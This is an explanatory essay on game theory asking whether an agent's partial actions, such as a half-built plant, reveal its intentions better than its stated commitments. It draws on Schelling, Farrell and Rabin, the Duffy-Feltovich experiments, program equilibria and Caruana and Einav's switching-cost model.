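# Whether observing an agent's partial actions makes its intentions more credible than its stated commitments do

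## What an observer can learn from words and from first steps

People, firms and governments often need to predict what someone else will do. They can listen to what the other party says about its plans, and they can watch what it has already begun to do, such as digging the first hole, sending the first troops across a river or, for an AI agent, taking the first steps of a long task. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, contributes a good deal to understanding both kinds of evidence. In game theory, an agent is anyone or anything that makes such choices.

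The starting point on commitment is *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by the American economist Thomas Schelling. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits the book with a fundamental influence on game theory. One of its central ideas is that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to back down. Schelling (1980) writes in the later edition that talk is no substitute for moves, because moves can bring visible losses and risks or narrow the mover's later choices. They have "an evidential quality that mere speech has not". He also warns that moves can be ambiguous about what an agent values, and that an agent can make them to deceive.

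Some of his examples involve actions that have only just begun. An invader may send a force far too small to win and prepare the main army afterwards, because the first move stakes so much prestige on the invasion that withdrawal becomes unthinkable. Someone who expects a threat meant to stop him from doing something, and cannot finish doing it before the threat arrives, may rush through a first stage that commits him to the rest.

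### A firm that says it will build a plant

Suppose one company, the incumbent, owns the only battery-cell plant in a region. A second company, the entrant, imports a few cells and now says it will build a plant there. The incumbent must decide whether to expand, which will lose money if the entrant builds and make money if it doesn't. The entrant would like the incumbent not to expand, even if it never builds, because it also sells imported cells in the region. It therefore has a reason to announce a plant it doesn't intend to finish.

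An incumbent with only a press release to go on is dealing with cheap talk, a message that is free to send and does not bind the sender. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, add that the listener cannot verify it. Such a message can still be useful. A speaker whose interests match the listener's has no reason to lie, and the two of them can settle a lot by talking.

A stated commitment is any declaration of what an agent will do, such as a press release. The term includes promises that the agent would lose something by breaking and promises that it cannot break. Only the second kind are binding commitments. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, says that a binding commitment must be observable to the other side and impossible for the agent to reverse. His example is a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel and throws it out the window.

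Companies have trouble finding anything as final as that. The entrant could sign a contract to pay a builder the full price of the plant whether or not it is built. But as Schelling pointed out, a penalty like this usually goes to someone, who may be willing to renegotiate. If the builder would release the entrant for half the price, the entrant would lose only half as much by backing out as the contract states. The contract is nearly irrevocable only when the builder is hard to reach or has no reason to renegotiate.

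Now suppose that the entrant publishes and signs nothing, but the incumbent's staff drive past the site and see excavators and fresh concrete. They have observed a partial action, meaning part of a course of action that is not yet complete. The entrant can still stop, but it would lose whatever it cannot recover from the site. This loss is a switching cost. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) models players who may change their minds as often as they like but pay such a cost each time. The larger the entrant's loss would be compared with its gain from stopping, the more firmly it is committed to continuing.

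Real firms do abandon projects, or at least pause them. Construction Dive (2025) reported that AESC, which makes battery cells for electric vehicles, had paused construction of a $1.6 billion plant in South Carolina. In *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, Christensen and Caves (1997) used a larger sample, from the North American pulp and paper sector, to study why firms abandon expansions they have already announced. Firms with little or no market share announced disproportionately many new projects and were also more likely to drop them. This was partly because more of their projects were on new sites, which carry more uncertainty than an extra machine at an existing mill. New sites don't fully explain the difference, though, because a small share also predicted abandonment among expansions at existing sites. Announcements by firms like the entrant in the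 example, a newcomer with an empty field, therefore deserve the most doubt.

The strongest predictor of abandonment in their model was a variable labeled "No date", presumably for projects that a firm announced without a completion date. Its coefficient corresponds to roughly thirty times the odds of abandonment, so some announcements are much more credible than others.

Green hydrogen, made from water with renewable electricity, allows a rough comparison by project stage. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2024) tracked projects that firms worldwide had announced for 2022. Of the capacity in the pipeline in 2021, 2% started up on schedule, 42% was delayed and 56% disappeared. The on-time share was 15% where backers had made a final investment decision or begun construction, and zero for projects still at the concept or feasibility stage.

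Projects with funding and construction under way evidently had better odds, though an 85% failure rate is still high. But a sincere firm can still finish late, and 2022 was a bad year for supply chains and electricity prices. The next year was not much better, as at most 14% of the capacity due in 2023 looked likely to arrive on time. A project under construction also has less left to do than one on paper, so it could finish more often even if its backers were no more serious than anyone else's.

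### Intentions and goals

The incumbent might want to know the entrant's intention, which is what it currently plans to do, or its goal, which is what it wants to bring about. The same goal can lead to many different intentions, each of which can also serve many other goals.

Suppose the walls are up and the entrant has installed coating machines that can only be used to make battery cells. The entrant now fairly clearly intends to finish the plant and make cells, but its goal is still uncertain. It may expect to profit from selling cells, want a subsidy that the regional government pays for new jobs, or hope that the incumbent will buy it out. Or its parent company may make cars and want a secure supply of batteries, even at a loss. The goal matters to the incumbent because a price cut might drive off an entrant that wants profit from cell sales but would not deter one that wants batteries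 for its parent's cars.

An observer can also know an agent's goal without knowing its intention. Suppose the entrant's owners have spent a decade trying to win customers in the region, so nobody doubts what they want, but all anyone has seen on the site is a cleared field. The owners could build a cell plant there, build a warehouse for imports, or sell the land and license their designs to somebody else.

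Farrell and Rabin similarly distinguish talk about private facts from talk about plans. A job applicant's ability is already fixed when she describes it, but her plan for the evening can still change, even in response to the listener's reply. An observer who correctly identifies an intention on Monday may therefore be wrong about it by Friday, even if nobody lied.

Goals tend to last longer, but they are harder to discover, both because agents may lie about them and because even honest agents may be unable to prove them. Schelling asks how a prisoner under torture could convince his captors that he does not know the secret they want. The prisoner desperately wants them to learn the truth but cannot prove it. An entrant that sincerely wants only a modest share of the market may have similar trouble reassuring the incumbent.

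### Types, equilibrium and updating

Game theorists use the word "type" for an agent's private characteristics, especially its preferences, which an observer does not know. Suppose the firm in the plant example could be one of two types. The sincere firm has low costs and would profit from a finished plant, so it intends to finish. The bluffer has high costs and would lose money on a finished plant, but gains if the incumbent holds back. Both types want money, but their intentions differ because their costs differ.

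Theorists usually predict what agents will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Suppose a simpler market has no secrets and room for one plant, and two firms are each deciding whether to build. A firm that builds alone earns $100 million, a firm that stays out earns nothing, and if both build, each loses $50 million. It is an equilibrium for the first firm to build and the second to stay out, because the first would give up $100 million by leaving and the second would lose $50 million by joining. The same holds with the roles reversed.

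In a third equilibrium, each firm builds with probability 2/3. The other firm then expects −50 × 2/3 + 100 × 1/3 = 0 from building, the same as from staying out, so it has no reason to change its own odds. If the firms choose independently, both build 4/9 of the time and neither builds 1/9 of the time, so the outcome is wasteful 5/9 of the time. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the firms will reach. This is one reason signals matter, where a signal is any observed word or action that can change beliefs about an agent. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) showed that cheap talk between potential entrants can reduce these coordination failures, but cannot eliminate them if the firms' interests conflict even slightly.

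An observer should interpret a signal by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The observer starts with the odds of one hypothesis against another and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the signal is under the first hypothesis as under the second.

Suppose the incumbent thinks a firm is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing, and that 95% of sincere firms and 90% of bluffers would issue the press release. Out of 100 firms of each type, 185 would issue it, and 95 of those would be sincere. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so seeing the press release raises the incumbent's estimate that the firm is sincere from 50% to about 51%.

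Suppose instead that the incumbent sees the firm lay a foundation, which 90% of sincere firms would do but only 30% of bluffers. Out of 100 sincere firms and 100 bluffers, 120 would lay one, and 90 of those would be sincere. The likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability that the firm is sincere rises from 50% to 75%. An incumbent that started at 10% would reach only 25% on the same evidence.

With the same figures, an observer can also learn from silence and inaction. Only 5 sincere firms and 10 bluffers would stay silent, so silence lowers the probability of sincerity to 33%, a far bigger change than the announcement produced. If the field is still empty after the time for laying a foundation has passed, the probability drops to 12.5%, because 10 sincere firms and 70 bluffers would have built nothing by then.

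All of these rates are assumptions, not measurements. We can't take them from the hydrogen figures, which give the share of projects at each stage that finished on time. To update, the incumbent needs the share of bluffers, and of sincere firms, that would ever have reached that stage. A foundation also wouldn't always give a ratio of 3. If a bluffer could resell the site with its foundation at no loss, perhaps 85% of bluffers would lay one, and the incumbent would learn about as little from the foundation as from the press release. Whether partial actions are more credible than stated commitments therefore depends on what determines these rates.

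### Five games

Much of the theory and nearly all of the laboratory evidence are based on a few small games. In the table, "settles" refers to Nash equilibria in which no player randomises.

| Game | The players' situation | Where play settles |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection | Both defect |
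| Stag hunt | Hunting stag pays best if both do it and fails for a lone hunter; rabbits are the safe choice | Both hunt stag, or both hunt rabbits |
| Chicken | Each wants to stand firm while the other yields, and the worst result comes if both stand firm | One stands firm, the other yields |
| Battle of the sexes | Two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events | Both at one event, or both at the other |
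| Minimum-effort game | Each member of a group pays for their own effort and earns a return set by the lowest effort in the group | Everyone at the same level, high or low |

In the experiments in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000), subjects played versions of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken that differ by a single number. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 10 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 50 in chicken, while defecting in return gets 40 in both. So in chicken, a player who can show that he has already started to defect will make a sensible opponent cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma he gains nothing by showing it, since the opponent was going to defect anyway.

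### Four ways in which a first step can matter

Back at the building site, the foundation can affect the incumbent's forecast in four ways:

- It changes the entrant's incentives, because the money is spent and less remains to pay before the plant can earn anything.
- It separates types, if a foundation costs a bluffer more than the bluff is worth.
- It reveals a plan, since an observer who already knows what the entrant wants can work out from the size and layout of the foundation what the entrant means to do next.
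- It gives others time to react, because a plant takes years to build and the incumbent can respond while the entrant is still able to stop.

The reaction need not favour whoever moved first. In the pulp and paper data, firms in less concentrated industries were more likely to abandon a project when rivals followed it with unexpected announcements. In more concentrated industries, such announcements made firms more likely to finish their own projects.

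## When a statement of intent is believed

Watching an entrant's building site is worthwhile only if the incumbent can learn something there that the entrant's announcement didn't reveal. How much more it can learn varies a lot, because the incumbent has good reason to believe some cheap talk and to doubt some signed promises.

### Two conditions for believing cheap talk

In 1996, Farrell and Rabin proposed two conditions for when a listener should believe cheap talk about what the speaker will do. Both start by assuming that the listener believes the message and chooses their own best response.

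A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to do what she said once the listener believed it. Otherwise, she has a reason to break her word as soon as she is believed. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, she plans to do what she said. If not, speakers with quite different plans may all send it.

Duffy and Feltovich applied these conditions to three games. In each game, the two players get 70 points each if both cooperate. In the stag hunt, cooperating means hunting stag and defecting means hunting rabbits.

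| Game | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Each, if both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Chicken | 50 | 80 | 40 |

Suppose Ann tells Ben that she will hunt stag. If he believes her, he will hunt stag too, because he then gets 70 instead of the 55 he would get from hunting rabbits. Ann then wants to keep her word for the same reason, so the message is self-committing. If she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 55 whatever Ben does, so she gains nothing by lying. The message is therefore also self-signalling, and Ben has good reason to believe it.

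In chicken, suppose Ann says that she will stand firm. If Ben believes her, he yields, because he gets 50 by yielding and 40 by standing firm. Ann then does best by standing firm, so her message is self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because she wants Ben to believe it even if she plans to yield, since she would then get 70 if he yields and 50 if he doesn't. The entrant's press release has the same weakness, since the entrant wants the incumbent to hold back whether or not it ever builds.

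A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma meets neither condition. If Ben cares only about points, he defects even if he believes the promise, so Ann gets 10 points by keeping it and 40 by breaking it. Duffy and Feltovich therefore expected messages to be most truthful in the stag hunt, less truthful in chicken, and least truthful when players promised to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

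The good result for the stag hunt depends on the rabbit hunter getting 55 whatever her partner hunts. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann described a version in which two stag hunters get 9 each and two rabbit hunters get 7 each. If one hunts rabbits and the other hunts stag, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Someone who plans to hunt rabbits therefore prefers her partner to hunt stag. She will say "stag" whatever she plans, so a careful listener should learn nothing from it.

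Gary Charness tested this objection in an experiment published in 2000. Messages helped pairs reach the better outcome when speakers sent them before choosing, but helped less when speakers sent them afterward. This may be because if Ann has already settled on rabbits, she can influence only Ben's choice, as in Aumann's argument. If she has not yet chosen, the conversation may also affect what she does.

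### Comparing words with past actions

Duffy and Feltovich also ran an experiment comparing cheap talk with observation. Groups of 20 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played ten rounds of each game, facing a different partner in every round of a game. Each point gave a player a 1% chance of winning a dollar.

In the control sessions, players knew nothing about their partners. In the talk sessions, from the second round on, the computer picked one member of each pair at random to send a message naming the action she intended to take. In the observation sessions, the computer showed one player what the other had done in the previous round with a different partner.

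The table shows the share of cooperative choices and, for the games with more than one equilibrium, the share of pairs that coordinated. Coordinating means making the same choice in the stag hunt and opposite choices in chicken.

| Outcome | Control | Talk | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Stag hunt, cooperation | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Stag hunt, coordination | 51% | 84% | 67% |
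| Chicken, cooperation | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| Chicken, coordination | 48% | 53% | 44% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, talk and observation raised cooperation by about the same amount, and both effects were significant at the 5% level. In the stag hunt, no differences in cooperation were significant, though there were only three sessions of each kind. Talk significantly raised coordination above the control level in that game, while observation fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. In chicken, observation significantly raised cooperation above the control level, but talk produced significantly more coordination than either observation or the control.

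Surprisingly, talk helped in the prisoner's dilemma. Players kept about half of their promises to cooperate, even though breaking them brought a higher payoff, and when they announced that they would defect, they did so about 85% of the time.

The counts of what players said, had done and went on to do also allow a direct comparison of the evidence, using likelihood ratios. In the prisoner's dilemma, 121 of the 140 senders who went on to cooperate had promised to, but so had 115 of the 220 who went on to defect. A promise was thus 86/52, or about 1.7, times as likely to come from a future cooperator as from a future defector. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

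| Game | Ratio for a promise to cooperate | Ratio for cooperation in the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Stag hunt | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Chicken | 1.1 | 1.6 |

In the two games where players had a reason to mislead, past actions were better evidence of cooperation than promises were. The ratio of 1.1 for talk in chicken is almost as low as the 1.06 assumed earlier for the entrant's press release. In the stag hunt, promises and past cooperation were about equally informative, but a player's announcement that she would hunt rabbits was much stronger evidence that she would do so than her having hunted them in the previous round, with a ratio of about 12 compared with about 4.

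Past actions were informative partly because people are consistent. Even in the control sessions of the prisoner's dilemma, where players could not see their partners' records, they cooperated 37% of the time if they had just cooperated and 16% of the time if they had just defected. An observed action was therefore mostly evidence of what kind of player someone was.

### When words and past actions conflict

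An observer often has both kinds of evidence, and the two may conflict. In *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich (2006) used the same three games but showed receivers both the sender's current message and her previous action. In half the sessions, receivers also saw the sender's previous message, so they could tell whether she had lied.

Having both a message and a past action to go on was generally no better than having one of them. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, results were about as good as with one signal, or better, when the two agreed, and about as poor as with no information when they conflicted. In chicken, whether they agreed made no significant difference to cooperation.

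A record of earlier lies was more useful, at least for predicting senders. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders who had kept a promise to cooperate kept their next one 85% of the time, while those who had broken it kept their next one 8% of the time. Senders who had announced that they would defect, and did, kept a subsequent promise to cooperate 26% of the time. That is over three times the rate for senders who had broken a promise to cooperate, but it is based on only 53 cases.

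Whether words or past actions deserve more weight when they conflict depends on how the two are compared. Duffy and Feltovich ran a regression that controlled for each subject's general tendency to cooperate. By this measure, senders' words were the better guide, since in all three games a sender who had defected but now promised to cooperate was more likely to cooperate than one who had cooperated but now announced defection.

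But someone meeting a stranger doesn't know the stranger's general tendency, and a past action is one of the few clues to it. In the prisoner's dilemma sessions without the record of earlier messages, the sender's past action matched her next one 73% of the time, while her message matched it only 56% of the time, so a receiver who could use only one signal should have used the action.

### Trusting a stranger with money

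A past defection in these games is hard to interpret because the player may have been greedy, may have been punishing someone, or may have expected the other player to defect. *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2009) avoids much of this problem by using a trust game. An investor starts with 2 points and can keep them or hand them to an allocator. If she hands them over, they grow to 8, and the allocator either splits them equally or keeps them all. The allocator knows that the investor has trusted him, so keeping the points can't be a response to bad treatment.

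Investing pays on average only if allocators split more than half the time. When investors had no information about allocators, they invested 40% of the time and allocators split 41% of the time. These rates barely changed, to 41% and 40%, when allocators could first announce "split" or "keep". When investors could instead see the allocator's most recent decision, they invested 63% of the time and allocators split 82% of the time. With both the announcement and the most recent decision, the rates were 71% and 88%, but the gain from adding the announcement was not significant.

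Investors chose to invest 83% of the time after seeing that the allocator had split, and 18% of the time after seeing that he had kept everything.

But splitting fell sharply in the last round, when allocators knew that no later investor would see their choice, to about the level in the sessions without observation. Many allocators had apparently been splitting to get the next investor's money. Bracht and Feltovich suggest that selfish allocators may have been imitating the few who liked to split, though they add that players may have failed to reason all the way back from the final round. If the first explanation is right, both types split while later investors could see their choices, and the selfish ones stopped in the last round. An allocator's good record was therefore least reliable in that round.

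None of these experiments involved a partial action. The subjects saw a finished choice that their partner had made towards somebody else, and the partner's next choice was still open. A half-built plant is different because the entrant would lose money by stopping. The subjects also chose in fixed rounds, so they could not revise their actions while the other side watched, unlike players in experiments that combine talk with continuous time. The results therefore show how a track record compares with a statement, but not how either compares with the first steps of the action an observer wants to predict.

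### When a track record can sustain cooperation

Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, worked out when seeing strangers' past actions can keep people cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, strangers meet at random, each sees a few of the other's past actions, and a small share of the population follows fixed habits regardless of payoffs. Joint cooperation gives each player 1, and joint defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 1 + g and a lone cooperator gets −l, so a player gains g by defecting against a cooperator and l by defecting against a defector.

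If g is larger than l, the only stable outcome is for everyone to defect, however many past actions people can see. A good record shows that a player is likely to cooperate, and likely cooperators are the most tempting to cheat in this case. A player who always defects therefore does better than one who builds a good record.

If g is smaller than l, cooperation can last as long as people see at least two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate with a partner who has no visible defections, sometimes defect against one who has a single visible defection, and always defect against one who has two or more. If they see only one past action, cooperation can last only if g is also at most 1.

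Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, rescaled in this way, has g = 1/3 and l = 1. Observation could therefore sustain cooperation in a long-running version of their game, which fits the rise from 22% to 40%. The fit is loose because their subjects knew the game would end after ten rounds, and players who care only about points should then defect throughout.

Seeing more of a stranger's past does not always help sustain cooperation. Heller and Mohlin show that if people see what both players did in a stranger's past encounters, cooperation can last only when g, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, is less than (l + 1)/2, where l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. If they see only how the stranger treated people who cooperated, cooperation can last in every prisoner's dilemma, because people can then defect against a defector without damaging their own record.

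### Promises that are costly to break

An observer can look for statements that the speaker would be penalized for breaking, instead of checking the speaker's record. Bracht and Feltovich mention that they had tried this in an earlier version of the trust game, in which an allocator lost money if he announced a split and then kept everything. Cooperation rose to very high levels when the penalty was high enough.

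Yet a larger penalty for breaking promises does not always help. Heller and Sturrock (2019), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, model two partners in a joint project who feel bad about breaking their word. Each partner chooses an effort x between 0 and 1, and receives the product of the two efforts minus cx²/2 for the burden of working, where c is between 1 and 2. Both would do well if they worked as hard as they could. But without promises, each partner's best response is the other's effort divided by c. Each therefore wants to do less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for neither to do anything.

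Now suppose that each partner first promises an effort s, and both promise at the same time. A partner who then delivers x loses λ(s − x)²/2, where λ measures how much he dislikes reneging, or going back on his word. Both know each other's λ. Partner i's best response is now

xᵢ = (xⱼ + λᵢsᵢ) / (c + λᵢ).

If λ is close to zero for both partners, the situation is nearly the same as before, so the promises do no good. If λ is very high for both, each does almost exactly what he promised. The promises are then completely credible, but neither partner can respond to what the other promised, so making a promise amounts to choosing an effort. Each therefore wants to promise a little less than the other, and both end up promising nothing.

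Promises work when λ is intermediate. My promise then makes me work harder, and my partner is still flexible enough to respond by working harder too. This gives each of us a reason to promise more than the other, until we both promise the maximum.

For two partners with the same λ, these equations imply that a partner gains by raising a promise only if λ > (c − 1)[(c + λ)² − 1]. With c = 1.1, this holds when λ is between about 0.03 and 7.8. At λ = 1, both partners promise full effort and deliver about 91% of it, earning about 0.37 each. At λ = 10, they would keep any promise much more faithfully, but they promise nothing and earn nothing. If c is above 1.25, no shared value of λ leads them to work.

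The partners can also differ in λ. If one has a high λ, the other has a low one, and effort is not too burdensome, the partner with the high λ can promise full effort and be believed, and the other adjusts to it. The partner who promises resembles Schelling's bargainer, who gains by giving up the freedom to back down while the other side can still respond.

### Commitments that others can verify

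The most credible statements of intent are binding commitments that others can check. An agent can also make its commitment conditional on what others have committed to. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a well-known example by Moshe Tennenholtz, in which two players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma each submit a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. If both submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both cooperate.

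With Duffy and Feltovich's payoffs, both players get 70. If one player submits a different program in order to defect, the other's program defects too, and the defector gets 40. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In the same game, a spoken promise to cooperate fails both of Farrell and Rabin's conditions. The program succeeds because the code the other side reads also determines the choice. However, it would defect against a program that behaves identically but has slightly different code, and researchers have since designed more tolerant versions.

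DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to private information. In their example, a country with a strong army could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors verify its strength, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point the rival could attack. So the country may refuse inspections and end up at war. A conditional device could withhold the information unless the rival's own device was committed to a peaceful settlement. They wrote in 2022 that existing systems lacked such abilities, and offered the model as an upper limit on how well agents could cooperate.

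Once an observer has verified that an agent cannot avoid doing something, a partial action can't make the observer any more certain that the agent will do it. Suppose the incumbent is 90% sure that the entrant will finish the plant, and then sees a foundation, which is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Its estimate rises to about 96%. An estimate of 99% would rise to about 99.7%, and an estimate of 100% couldn't rise at all. The foundation might still help the incumbent work out how large the plant will be, when it will open, or what the entrant wants it for.

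Few real commitments are fully credible. To be certain of one, an observer would have to check that the agent made it, that nobody can release the agent from it, and that the agent will be able to carry it out. Some commitments are also only partly binding when an observer first hears of them, because communication can become binding step by step.

### When only the agent knows how binding a promise is

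An observer can often read a promise but can't tell how much the agent would lose by breaking it. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) studies this problem using a model of debt. An issuer offers an investor an interest rate r, and the investor decides how much to invest. If he invests i, the issuer gains 2i from her project and owes him i(1 + r). She can repay or default. If she defaults, a court seizes her endowment and gives it to him. An issuer with a large endowment has more to lose by defaulting, so her promise is more binding, but only she knows how large her endowment is.

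If the investor could see that the endowment was at least 0.75, the issuer would offer a rate of 50%, he would invest 0.5, and she would earn 0.25. If he could see that it was only 0.1, the highest rate she could credibly offer would be about 9%. He would invest about 0.09, and she would earn about 0.08.

Now suppose the endowment is secret, and the investor thinks there is an 80% chance that it is large. In one equilibrium, both types of issuer offer 50% and the investor cautiously puts in 0.2. The issuer with the large endowment repays and earns 0.1, while the one with the small endowment defaults and earns 0.3, so both earn more than 0.08.

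Li argues that a standard rule called the Intuitive Criterion eliminates this equilibrium. Under the rule, the investor should not attribute an unexpected offer to a type that would lose by making it no matter how he responded, provided that some other type could gain. Suppose an issuer offers a rate just under 20%. If the investor were sure of repayment, he would invest just under 0.2. An issuer who plans to default doesn't care about the interest rate, so she would lose from the slightly smaller investment. An issuer who plans to repay would get almost the same investment at a much lower rate, and earn about 0.16 instead of 0.1. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from an issuer with a large endowment. Such an issuer would then gain by making the offer, so she would not keep to the original equilibrium.

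The two types can't settle on different offers either. If the investor trusted one offer more and invested more in response, the issuer with the small endowment would copy it and default. The only outcome left is for both types to offer about 9% and earn about 0.08. An issuer who could easily have kept a much larger promise does no better than one who could not, even if the investor thinks her endowment is very likely large.

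The incumbent in the plant example has a similar problem, although it is not a party to the entrant's building contract. It can read the penalty in the contract, but perhaps only the entrant knows how little the builder would accept to cancel the contract.

Li's result depends on the Intuitive Criterion and on the two sides dealing with each other only once. Earlier models of repeated relationships gave the opposite result, that private information about commitment does affect the terms people agree on. In those models, a party keeps its promises partly because it wants the relationship to continue.

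In the one-off case, Li shows that publishing information about issuers helps only if it rules out the weakest type. If a rating agency sorts issuers into bands, each issuer borrows on the terms the weakest issuer in her band would get. Evidence that most issuers in a band have large endowments doesn't help them if the investor still thinks one of them could have a small endowment.

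## How a first step changes what the agent will do next

The builder can release the entrant from a contract, but the entrant can't recover the money it has spent on the foundation. Once the foundation is in place, the entrant has less left to spend than when it issued its press release, so it may want to finish a plant that it never meant to build.

### Money spent and incentives changed

Suppose the plant costs $100 million to build and would then earn $80 million. The firm would lose $20 million by building it, so if it announces the plant, it is bluffing. Now suppose it lays a $40 million foundation that nobody else can use, to make the bluff more convincing. Finishing the plant costs another $60 million and brings in $80 million. The firm now does better by finishing, because it would lose $20 million overall instead of the $40 million it would lose by stopping.

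A firm that cares only about money should finish when

V − C > R,

where V is what the finished plant will earn, C is the cost still to pay, and R is what the firm would recover by stopping. Past spending does not appear in this condition. It affects what the firm does next only if it changes one of the three terms, and many ways of spending money change none of them, or change two of them by the same amount. In the table, V is always $80 million, and the other amounts are also in millions of dollars.

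| What the firm has done | C | R | V − C | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 0 | −20 | Doesn't build |
| Spent 40 on advertising the plant | 100 | 0 | −20 | Doesn't build |
| Laid a foundation that it can resell for 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | Stops |
| Laid a foundation that nobody else can use | 60 | 0 | 20 | Finishes |
| Accepted a grant of 25 that it must repay if it doesn't finish | 100 | −25 | −20 | Finishes |

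The advertising is a pure sunk cost. The incumbent might infer something from it about what kind of firm would pay for it, but it gives the firm no new reason to build. With the grant, the firm has spent nothing, but it will now build the plant because backing out has become more expensive than going ahead.

A sincere firm also becomes more committed as it builds. If it expects the plant to earn $130 million, it will decide to build, but it would cancel before breaking ground if its forecast fell below $100 million. Once it has laid the foundation, which it can't sell, it would cancel only if the forecast fell below $60 million. A moderate fall in the price of cells would then no longer stop the project, but a collapse still could. This is one reason firms sometimes abandon projects after starting construction.

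The incumbent can see the concrete, but it may not know what a warehouse company would pay for the site. If it doesn't, its problem is much like the investor's in Li's debt model.

Economists have sometimes overlooked the cost of reversing a first step. One theory held that an established firm could keep rivals out by filling a market with its own products. Caruana and Einav recall Kenneth Judd's 1985 objection that this strategy is credible only if products are expensive to withdraw as well as to launch. If withdrawal is cheap, the firm may prefer to pull a product once a rival arrives rather than compete with the rival.

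### Commitment that grows as a deadline approaches

A builder usually becomes committed gradually, and its rival can respond along the way. In Caruana and Einav's model, two players each make a choice that they can change at many moments before a fixed deadline. The first choice is free, but the cost of a change rises from zero at the start to more than any possible benefit just before the deadline. Each player's payoff is determined by both players' choices at the deadline, minus any switching costs that player has paid. Both players know all of this from the start.

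Costs might rise in this way if a new market is due to open on a known date, for example because a patent expires. Suppliers can charge more as the date approaches, and penalties for cancelling contracts may grow. The equipment a firm has bought may also become more specialised, so it would resell for less.

Caruana and Einav give an example with an incumbent and an entrant. "Fighting" could mean building extra capacity for a price war. The first number in each cell is the incumbent's payoff and the second is the entrant's.

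| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Incumbent doesn't fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If each player could make only one, irreversible choice, the result would depend on who chose first. If the entrant chose first, it would enter, because the incumbent would then get 5 by not fighting and only 2 by fighting. If the incumbent chose first, it would commit to fighting, and the entrant would stay out to avoid losing 10.

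In the example, time instead runs from 0 to 20. The players take turns, each getting a chance to move every 0.02 units of time, and changing a choice at time t lowers a player's payoff by t. We can find out what they will do by working backwards from the deadline.

After time 10, nobody changes anything, because a single change costs more than 10, the most that anyone could gain from it. An entrant would gain that much by leaving a market in which the incumbent is fighting.

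Between times 5 and 10, the only change still worthwhile is for an entrant facing a fight to leave, which it does as soon as it can because waiting makes leaving more expensive. The incumbent can no longer gain by starting a fight. If the entrant is in the market and the incumbent is not fighting, the incumbent is due to earn 5. Fighting would drive the entrant out and raise those earnings to 10, but switching would cost more than the extra 5.

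Just before time 5, the switch costs slightly less than 5, so the incumbent would fight. The entrant knows that if it is still in the market then, the incumbent will start a fight and force it to leave, so it prefers to leave earlier, when leaving costs less. The same reasoning applies at every earlier moment, so the entrant never enters.

The entrant also can't wait for the threat to expire. The incumbent remains willing to fight until time 5, but after time 3 entering costs more than the 3 it could bring in at most. The entrant therefore stays out, and the incumbent doesn't need to fight. The incumbent earns 12, the entrant earns nothing, and neither pays a switching cost. The incumbent does better than in either of the results with a single irreversible choice.

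Suppose that the entrant nevertheless began, perhaps by mistake. What it would do next depends on both the date and the incumbent's current choice:

| Time | If the incumbent is not fighting | If the incumbent is fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 | Leaves, expecting a fight | Leaves |
| From 5 to 10 | Stays | Leaves |
| After 10 | Stays | Stays |

An observer who saw the same half-built plant at times 4, 7 and 12 should make a different forecast each time, because the entrant becomes committed gradually, in a process Caruana and Einav call a "commitment ladder". At time 7, the entrant is committed to staying in a peaceful market but not to staying in a price war, so the observer would have to look at the incumbent as well as the plant.

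### Who gives way

Caruana and Einav worked out the result for a family of entry games like this one. When both firms face the same switching costs, the outcome depends on which firm would gain more by backing down from a fight. In the example, the incumbent would gain 3, by earning 5 instead of 2, and the entrant would gain 10. An incumbent that is fighting therefore becomes committed to fighting at time 3, while the entrant would still leave at any time up to 10.

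If the entrant would lose only 2 in a price war, the result reverses. It would be committed to staying from time 2, when the incumbent would still rather give up the fight, so the entrant enters at the start and the incumbent lets it in. Taking the first step earlier would not have helped the original entrant, because it had too much to gain by turning back.

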